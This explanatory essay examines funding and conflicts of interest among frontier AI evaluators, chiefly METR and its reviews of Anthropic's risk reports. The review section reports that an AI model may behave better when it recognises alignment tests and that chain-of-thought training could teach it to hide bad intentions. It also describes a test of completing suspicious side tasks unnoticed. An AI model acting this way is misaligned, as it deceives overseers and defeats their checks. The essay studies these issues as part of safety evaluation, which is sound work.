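Even a House of Commons committee has not been able to see the full text. In November the committee, which covers business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, answered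 the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

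## Philanthropic funding as an interest of its own

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines 75 public system cards, which developers publish when they release a model. It matches every evaluation in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had taken money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

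A small set of foundations, companies and governments recurred among the evaluators' funders, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if grants had gone to evaluators at random. Funders specialise, so some concentration beyond chance is unsurprising, and grants for malaria research would probably show it too. The finding doesn't show that any funder influenced a result, but it does mean that three evaluators named in a system card may not have three separate sources of money.

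The researchers could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, so they would miss an anonymous donor. The 68% figure also counts a quick automated test the same as weeks of expert work, and it includes only work that developers chose to cite in their system cards. METR's separately published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are among the most searching outside work on any developer, would not count unless a system card cited them.

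### Who pays the evaluators

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the most prominent funder of AI safety work. It began as a way to give away the money of Good Ventures, the foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz launched in 2011 with his wife, Cari Tuna. It now advises other donors too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Coefficient's own admission that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and its request that other donors "correct our blind spots". (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

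METR's donors are more varied than critics of the field often suggest. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Other donors include long-established foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Some money comes from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine gifts from several donors, and some comes on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

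Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the list, though METR also thanks "many others". The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether a donor supplies 2% of METR's income or half.

### Donors who own part of a developer

Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first big funding round. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then also a major funder of work on AI risk, later paid $500 million for non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold Anthropic shares and used the proceeds to help repay customers, Fortune (2025) reported, so that stake no longer matters to evaluators.

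Moskovitz and Tuna still have a stake in Anthropic. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that they moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. They also gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, values the Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion and says they make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Those figures are unconfirmed, but a gain of that size is plausible because Anthropic's value has risen steeply since early 2025.

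Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer get richer when Anthropic's shares rise. The groups they fund still have an interest in the share price, and the transfer may even strengthen it. A private investor can keep the gains, but money in a charitable vehicle should eventually go to charity, so a rise in the shares means larger grants for somebody. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to bring up such transfers and asked whether putting a nonprofit between the company and its evaluators cuts off influence.

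In an online discussion, Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, probably from ordinary venture capitalists, and that he can give more when he is richer. He also thought the world would need his donations most if AI advanced quickly, which is when the shares should do best. He admitted that he had hesitated because investing might signal approval of the company. Another participant had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

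At least one of METR's important funding sources therefore has a direct link to an early Anthropic investor. The link through Jane Street is much weaker. Anthropic names the firm as a significant investor in its Series H round, but the METR donors linked to it are individuals who work or worked there. They may own no Anthropic shares, although the firm's profits could affect their pay.

### Holden Karnofsky's route from funder to developer

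Karnofsky has funded the field, collaborated with an evaluator and worked for a developer. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive. The Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes Open Philanthropy as one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017, the year of the $30 million gift, until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Her brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky.

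In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch responsible scaling policies, safety policies that set capability thresholds. Anthropic adopted one that year. Karnofsky began advising the company on it about a year later and joined full-time in January 2025. He then led the policy's February 2026 rewrite, which he defends in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new version moves towards outside review of the company's safety claims, and METR has become the main outside reviewer.

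He has been open about the conflict. In 2023 he said he regularly began meetings by mentioning his marriage if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it. He also said that his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, and that the conflict might rule him out of a formal role in setting safety standards. His job at Anthropic at least makes his loyalty obvious. But his disclosures can't show a sceptic that someone with no tie to Anthropic also examined the idea and thought it sound.

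Karnofsky himself has raised a related problem, writing that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review the company (quoted in Transformer).

### The money coming from Anthropic's staff

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their shares at about $99 billion in October. After the company's listing, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the pledge at $112 billion, more than 25 times what Coefficient Giving and its predecessor had given away in total by early 2026. Anthropic itself describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, so the founders could still change their minds. The company also matches employees' donations, by up to three to one.

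Anthropic also plans to give as a company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so any grant it made to an evaluator would be Anthropic's money.

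Some evaluators already rely on developers' staff for funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted. Transluce refuses money from anyone who wants editorial control, and it promises to publish the same percentages every year. Readers can therefore decide how much to discount its findings, with more to go on than most evaluators disclose. But because nearly a third of its income comes from Anthropic's staff, Transluce comes close to failing Anthropic's own standard of financial independence.

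METR doesn't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". In March 2026 it had described a looser formal rule to Transformer, under which it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

METR's current rule is a serious restriction, and it could become expensive with so much Anthropic money about to arrive. Even so, its wording doesn't cover investors or former employees, including those who left with a fortune in shares. It is less clear how the rule applies to pooled funds. Transformer expects Longview and the Astralis Foundation, which both already support METR, to receive money from Anthropic's staff. An employee who gives to a pooled fund without choosing the recipients hasn't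 directed money to METR, but some of it could still end up there.

Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks what models can do, accepts money from developers. When Transformer asked in March, the Center for AI Safety and two research organisations, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees.

Grantmakers also have conflict-of-interest rules, but these don't cover the largest financial interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their close friends, romantic partners, past employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then tell the other decision-makers about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or recommend that the person withdraw from the grant. Staff also can't trade shares on a restricted list. These are good rules for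 a grant officer whose partner works at Anthropic, but they apply to team members, and the largest Anthropic stake connected to Coefficient belongs to its main donor's charitable vehicle.

### Whether donors' shares make evaluators go easy

Critics use these facts to support three charges, and Bass's post makes all of them. It argues that METR can't afford to harm Anthropic because Anthropic shares finance METR's funders, that the same funders pay for journalism promoting "AI Doom", and that everyone involved belongs to one community. The charges need separate tests because they predict different mistakes. An evaluator that protected Anthropic would understate the company's risks, while one that promoted doom would exaggerate them.

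The financial criticism is that donors profit when a developer does well, so the evaluators they fund judge it leniently. If this is true, reports on Anthropic, in which the donors have a stake, should be too favourable, and reports on its rival OpenAI might be too harsh. A participant in an online discussion among effective altruists predicted both effects, and also thought people might hold back from criticising Anthropic even if their donors would never have punished them for it.

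Someone could in principle test this prediction by giving reviewers the same evidence under different company names, or by comparing how one evaluator treats similar failings at several developers. METR's spring report covers four developers but is little help, because METR avoided the comparisons that would best show whether it favours one of them.

The direct financial incentive is probably small for any one evaluator. Suppose a foundation holds $8 billion of a developer's shares, roughly Bass's figure for Good Ventures, and gives away 5% of its assets a year. Suppose also that a tenth of that giving goes to evaluators, and one evaluator gets a tenth of their share, or $4 million a year. If that evaluator publishes a harsh report and the share price falls by 5%, the foundation loses $400 million and cuts its yearly giving by $20 million. Evaluators together then lose $2 million a year,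 and the one that wrote the report loses $200,000. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months, so that loss would matter little to an organisation of its size.

But if the foundation resented the report and withdrew its funding, the evaluator would lose the full $4 million, twenty times as much. The charge therefore depends mostly on whether donors would punish criticism and much less on what happens to the shares.

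The nearest public allegation of such behaviour comes from Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US. Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. A grantmaker could also turn down a protest group because it thinks protests don't work. Still, donors could shape the field without pressuring anyone, by funding groups that measure models and leaving out groups that want to stop companies from building them. Even if every evaluation they paid for were honest, the public would hear less from the groups they left out.

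Bak-Coleman objects on grounds of legitimacy. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies and "Carboniferous Giving" as the charity. Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own test for a conflict, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

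Many reasonable outsiders would. The oil comparison is unfair in one respect, because Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, so its donors' concern can't have begun as a way to protect their shares. But a donor can both fear a technology and profit from it, and readers can't tell which motive is stronger. They may not even know about the shares. In a second post, Bak-Coleman complains that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an investor who backs a developer and whose charity funds the developer's evaluator, and says that no specific question on the standard's checklist would reveal this.

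### Whether belief in catastrophe makes evaluators exaggerate

If the ideological charge is right, evaluators should err in the opposite direction. Donors who think AI may kill everyone may fund evaluators who share that view, and those evaluators may read ambiguous results as signs of danger. This bias should affect reports on every developer, including Anthropic. It should be strongest where evidence is thin and judgement matters most, as with misalignment, and weakest where results are easy to check.

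This charge underlies much of the dispute over effective altruism, in which critics have singled out individuals at METR, according to Curi. The evaluators and Anthropic also share ties to the movement. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. The Amodeis, however, have distanced themselves from the movement.

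White House officials who think evaluators are too close to the leading companies haven't offered a more independent alternative. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself. One official said that the companies have the most expertise and should agree on what they want. Self-policing would remove the evaluators' donors from the process, but it would leave the judgement to people with far larger financial interests. At Anthropic, many of those people also hold the same beliefs about AI.

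The ideological and financial charges can both be true. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have allowed and promoted somewhat frightening test results because such results make their products sound powerful. He warns that this makes outsiders suspect evaluators of helping with the publicity. An evaluator with both biases would overstate what a model can do and how well the company controls it. Each error would help the developer, since customers want powerful models and regulators want controlled ones.

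Anyone checking for bias therefore has to look separately at claims about abilities and claims about safeguards. Bass exaggerates in saying that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no cash from developers, though it arguably has an indirect interest through its donors.

### Whether a single community shares its mistakes

The third charge is that donors, staff and reviewers come from the same community, so they tend to make the same mistakes and nobody notices. This can happen without greed or fear of catastrophe, and it need not bias evaluators in one direction. They might all underestimate one danger and overestimate another. The warning sign would be agreement among them that later turned out to be wrong.

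Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. But if they learned the same assumptions, and so would either all catch the flaw or all miss it, the chance stays at 20%, however many of them the developer hires. A regulator who treated their three clean reports as independent would then be far too confident in them.

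Bak-Coleman gives examples of the overlap. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser who heads Guidelight, has also worked at Longview Philanthropy and at a research centre with effective altruist funding, and co-founded a forecasting institute with similar funding. Gyges focuses on METR and Anthropic, calling METR "not meaningfully independent" and arguing that the idea that it could check Anthropic is so implausible that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That accusation is hard to reconcile with METR's frankness about its ties.

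Responsible scaling policies are a good example of a shared error. The 2023 proposal from METR and Karnofsky assumed that tests of a model's abilities would show fairly clearly when AI became dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks it overestimated the tests and underestimated what he calls the grey zone, a long period in which a company can't show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high. Anthropic has been in this position over biological weapons since May 2025, and a well-resourced randomised trial had not settled the matter nine months later.

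That mistake didn't clearly favor or disadvantage developers. It came from a view of evidence that the funder, the evaluator and the company all held, and correcting it took more than two years. People outside these organizations had doubted the policies from the start, though some did so for reasons Karnofsky rejects, such as the idea that the policies were meant to bring about a voluntary pause.

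People outside the community may also notice different gaps. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it has its own reason to find fault. But its commercial interest differs from a foundation's, and a reviewer with a different bias can catch an error that the others missed.

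### Safety advocates who think evaluations help the companies

Some of the harshest critics of evaluators fear AI more than most evaluators do. An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI companies* that even accurate evaluations do harm. The adviser thinks companies should have to prove that their research is safe, because experts have already warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evaluators instead put the burden of proof on the public, the adviser argues, by letting development go ahead until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

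The adviser also objects that evaluators use donations and taxes to test companies' models for free, while the companies give up almost nothing in return. The essay says that, as far as its author knows, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model before release. It also repeats the third charge, that evaluators who share a culture with the companies will test for the same things, and notes that Apollo Research began with money from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded OpenAI.

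Parts of this case have weakened. During SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a version that refused more, which modestly constrained the testing. The adviser also complains that evaluators avoid mentioning extinction, and found only two search results for the word on METR's website. But METR now says openly that it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, and that humanity as a whole could lose control.

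A commenter on the essay replied that laws on AI do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped to get such laws passed. Another thought legislators would find it easier to require outside testing if competent testers were already at work. The first commenter also compared the burden of proof for AI to that for medicines. American drug makers have had to prove both safety and effectiveness only since 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. That comparison supports building up evaluators now, but it won't reassure someone who thinks the first AI disaster could leave no chance to strengthen the rules afterwards.

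Another commenter made the adviser's best point more precisely. Telling an official that a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may leave the official more complacent about AI than the evidence warrants, even if the claim is true. If so, the harm comes from what the official infers, so a more independent evaluator would cause just as much.

### Why the field had so few funders

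Defenders of philanthropic funding have a strong case that there would have been far fewer evaluators without donors who already worried about AI. When the field began, governments had no settled way to pay for outside evaluations, and developers, the other obvious source of money, had the most direct conflict of interest. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press for a common fund, paid for by developers, acknowledges that philanthropy helped to fill the gap but describes it as unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale needed.

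This explains how the concentration arose, but it doesn't reduce the resulting conflicts, and it is a weaker excuse in 2026 than it was in 2020. Pew, Packard and a British government institute now support METR, so an evaluator can raise money from funders with no evident stake in a frontier developer and no special attachment to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving has asked for more such funders. But the largest new fortune available to the field belongs to Anthropic's founders and staff. Evaluators that accept money from them will have more donors, but also a closer tie to a company they may have to review.

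## Whether such ties change what experts conclude

Studies of courts, pollution control and medicine have found that experts' conclusions tend to favour whoever hired or paid them. Comparable evidence about AI barely exists. The best record is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews weaken the charge that METR is too lenient, but are less useful for judging whether it exaggerates danger.

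### Hiring an expert for one side

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their case files. The researchers led each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence, chosen at random, had retained them. The experts then scored each offender on two standard instruments for judging risk.

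Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap for a single offender was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. The gaps were generally wider on a psychopathy checklist, which calls for judgements about traits such as remorse, than on an instrument that relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

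Being hired to oppose someone can therefore bias an expert just as being hired to defend them can. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts drifted up, the defence's drifted down, or both. Adversarial reviewers will probably find more faults than a neutral reader would, and some of those may not be real.

The difference between the two instruments probably carries over to AI. A reviewer has little room to favour anyone when reporting an automated test score, but a great deal when judging whether the risk of misalignment is "low". The experiment differs from AI evaluation in other ways. The forensic experts worked alone and never had to defend their scores in public, whereas AI evaluators usually work in teams and publish their reasons, which should limit favouritism somewhat. But the forensic experts had only brief contact with the side they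 thought had hired them, while an embedded evaluator may spend months with a developer's staff.

### Letting a company choose and pay its checker

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left the old system in place for about half of 473 plants. At the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

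Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest people. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution.

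Developers who choose and pay their own evaluators, as Anthropic does with Accenture, have recreated part of the old Gujarat system. But the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the improvement. Gujarat's auditors were also misreporting measurements that a second technician could check with the same equipment. No instrument can measure the true risk from an AI model, so a biased evaluator wouldn't have to falsify anything and would be much harder to catch.

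Medical research is a closer parallel to the tests that developers run on their own models. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they scored no worse on the usual checks for bias and did better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment.

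Those checks may miss important choices, such as which rival treatment to compare against, which outcomes to report and whether to publish at all. Companies may also sponsor studies of products that are more likely to work, which would produce part of the gap without any bias. AI developers make similar choices about which tests to run and how hard to try to draw out an ability. But a drug company nearly always wants a positive result, while an AI developer wants a high score on a programming test and a low one on a weapons test. Any bias in developers' results may therefore run in different directions on different kinds of test.

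### Ties to one company or several

A tie to one company may sway experts more than ties to several. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed votes from 1997 to 2011 by nearly 1,400 members of the panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. Members with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board but no competitor's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such leaning.

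The study was observational, so the ties may not have caused the votes. A company presumably invites people onto its advisory board because they already like its products. Still, the pattern is mildly reassuring about METR, which takes free tokens from five developers, and less reassuring about an evaluator with one dominant client.

The reassurance is limited because AI developers' interests overlap. When a panel rejects a drug, the company's competitors often gain, so a tie to a competitor gives an adviser a reason to oppose approval. AI developers compete too, but they all benefit if evaluators interpret capability thresholds loosely. An evaluator with ties to five of them may have no reason to favour one over another and still have a reason to be lenient with all five.

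### Disclosing the tie

METR discloses more than most evaluators, but one experiment suggests that disclosure can make bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied 147 students. Some estimated the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had seen it up close.

Advisers who were paid more when students' estimates were accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the estimates were high suggested an average of $20.16 if the researchers kept this incentive secret, and $24.16 if they disclosed it. The students discounted the disclosed advice, but by too little, so disclosure still raised their average estimate by $1.33. The researchers thought that some advisers had exaggerated to offset the expected discount, and that others had felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

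The students who gave advice about the coins had no professional reputation to lose and would never advise the same person again. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found in later experiments that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a duty to put their clients first. METR's staff have such a duty and a public record to protect, so there is little reason to think that its disclosures make its reports worse. The result about the people receiving the advice is more worrying, because a reader of a heavily redacted report, like a student looking at the jar from across the room, will struggle to work out how much to discount what METR says about the parts only METR has seen.

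### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published a review of Anthropic's risk claims every few months since October 2025. These are its main challenges and what happened afterwards:

| Review | What METR challenged | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Whether Claude Opus 4 would reveal misaligned goals in its written reasoning, and how much its alignment tests proved | Anthropic corrected a private answer about training and revised its report |
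| March 2026 | The strength of the alignment evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lack of evidence about the limits of its abilities | Anthropic prepared a revised version, which METR also reviewed |
| May 2026 | A staff survey that served as the main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research | Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey |
| November 2026 | The public claim that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two | Five days later Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though nothing public shows that METR caused this |

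The October 2025 review contains the clearest case of a reviewer's question changing the evidence. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the model. One concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, because such pressure could teach the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the amount had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

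METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading, but completed only one interview before publishing. It acknowledged at the time that its methods weren't robust against a developer trying to game the review.

An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems and that some of the remaining ones were new. Readers can't check whether METR softened its criticism instead unless they see the drafts. In 2026 METR began publishing its original reviews alongside the updated ones, so readers can now see which objections it dropped and why.

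In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* objected that Opus 4.6 might behave better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, and suspected that there was more. While answering METR's questions, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiment on how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about unnoticed errors in other experiments.

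The harshest review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), came in May and criticized the survey of 16 employees on which Anthropic's argument mainly rested. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the result would have looked reassuring.

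Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five was the employee whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But a company that questions only the worrying answers will tend to get reassuring results, even if everyone involved is honest.

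METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because of evidence that emerged in the months after the model's release. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues published what they called a "relatively lightweight" review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. The November review drew on far more evidence, but Anthropic's public statements had begun to change before it appeared. Early that month, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model hadn't met it. Both statements can be true, because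 the safety document is about a single model and the company's announcement is about its overall rate of progress.

### Whether this record shows leniency or alarmism

METR's objections are evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. METR published the details of the staff survey a few months before Anthropic's stock market listing, and corrected the company's account of its progress two weeks before the listing. An evaluator that wanted to protect the company would be very unlikely to do either.

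A sceptic can point to METR's overall verdicts. METR rated 36 of Anthropic's claims across its October, March and updated May reviews. It agreed with 27, mostly agreed with 7, was uncertain about 2 and disagreed with none. A reviewer who wanted to look rigorous without upsetting the company might criticise the reasoning and then endorse the conclusion. The simpler explanation is that the models of that period posed little risk, as even a hostile reviewer might have agreed. The record therefore rules out crude favouritism but not a mild form that affects only the conclusions.

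The same objections aren't evidence against the charge of alarmism, because an evaluator that exaggerated danger would have raised them too. None of the 12 issues in the October 2025 review was that Anthropic had overstated a danger. This isn't suspicious in itself, because Anthropic was arguing that its models were safe, and a reviewer looking for weaknesses would mostly find places where the argument was too reassuring.

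Invented numbers can illustrate how an evaluator's findings affect the charges that it is lenient or alarmist. Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to be lenient, neutral or alarmist, and that the chance it publishes a harsh criticism of a report's evidence is 20% if it is lenient, 60% if neutral and 90% if alarmist. If it publishes one, the chance that it is lenient falls from 33% to 12%, but the chance that it is alarmist rises to 53%. Suppose it then agrees that the overall risk is very low, which a lenient evaluator would do 95% of the time, a neutral one 70% and an alarmist one 20%. The chance that it is alarmist then drops to 23%, and it is most likely neutral, with a 53% chance.

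METR's best defence against charges of leniency and alarmism is its record of both criticisms and endorsements. In March it accepted that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's models had changed by then, so METR's March verdict may well have been correct, but METR was clearly not quicker than the company to raise the alarm.

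METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, published alongside the November review, is a better test because the evidence was ambiguous and the conclusion alarming. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. If so, bias towards their expectations is a less likely explanation for the result. A written forecast from before the project would be much stronger evidence of what the team expected than a commentator's account.

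METR's own staff can also interpret the same finding differently. METR's review called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. The next day, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

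Cotra also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, she reasoned, the search for better algorithms must be going two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI isn't making grow any faster. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to that search, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She then raised her guess to about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff's informal polls.

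Each step is reasonable, and Cotra stresses how uncertain the answer is. But if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the same calculation would give roughly three to five times instead of four to nine. People could choose whichever assumption suited their inclination to worry or relax, and a reviewer could not point to a mistake in either choice.

Anthropic's announcement on 10 November supports Cotra's reading, since the company has commercial reasons not to exaggerate a danger that could slow it down. But the announcement doesn't settle the question, because investors may welcome such news and the two organisations may share mistaken assumptions.

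### What evidence could separate the explanations

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether ties to industry change the results of AI evaluations. The ICML study of evaluation funding recorded who paid, but it can't show whether the results varied with the funder.

The closest available evidence comes from occasional comparisons between a developer's result and an outsider's on the same test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch had built the test with OpenAI's money and still published the lower figure. OpenAI may have used more computing power, the released model wasn't the one it had tested in December, and the set of problems had changed, so a single comparison like this can't separate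 bias from ordinary differences in method.

A proper study would remove the developer's name from the evidence and give the same evidence to teams with different funders. One team might depend on philanthropy, another on fees from developers and a third on a government, and a fourth might consist of academics who doubt that AI is especially dangerous. Each team would estimate how likely the model was to have crossed a given threshold. If the philanthropically funded team consistently gave higher probabilities than the others, this would support the charge of alarmism, though it could also mean that the other teams had missed something.

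The organisers could avoid that ambiguity by planting errors in the files. Suppose each file contains ten errors that understate the model's risk and ten that overstate it. A neutral team might find eight of each. A lenient team would find more of the overstatements, and an alarmist team would find more of the understatements. A team that simply lacked expertise would miss many of both. The organisers could score the results without knowing the model's true risk.

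The organisers could also test the effect of being hired by one side by copying the forensic experiment and telling each reviewer, at random, that either the developer or one of its critics had hired them. If each reviewer assessed one file, an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the biggest in that experiment would require about 46 reviewers. Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would require about 128, roughly five times METR's technical staff. Fewer reviewers would be needed if each assessed several files, and a trial about weapons tests could recruit biologists. For misalignment, though, there may be too few qualified reviewers to measure their bias.

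Developers would have to supply the files. Sharing evidence about models that are two or three years old would carry less commercial risk, and experts would still need the same kinds of judgement to assess most of it. Disguising which company the files came from would be harder, because anyone experienced enough to judge an Anthropic risk report has probably read several and might recognise the next one from its structure alone.

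## Rules for declaring, limiting and offsetting conflicts

The organisations that check frontier developers mostly write their own conflict-of-interest rules, which rely on disclosure far more than on exclusion. Critics have found gaps in these rules. Some would be very easy to close, but a rule that barred everyone with a tie to a developer might leave no competent reviewers.

### The rules in force

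The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The twelve-member AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, was an early adopter of the standard, as were METR and SecureBio.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It must also publish and follow its own conflict-of-interest policy, so how strict the rules are depends a good deal on what each evaluator writes.

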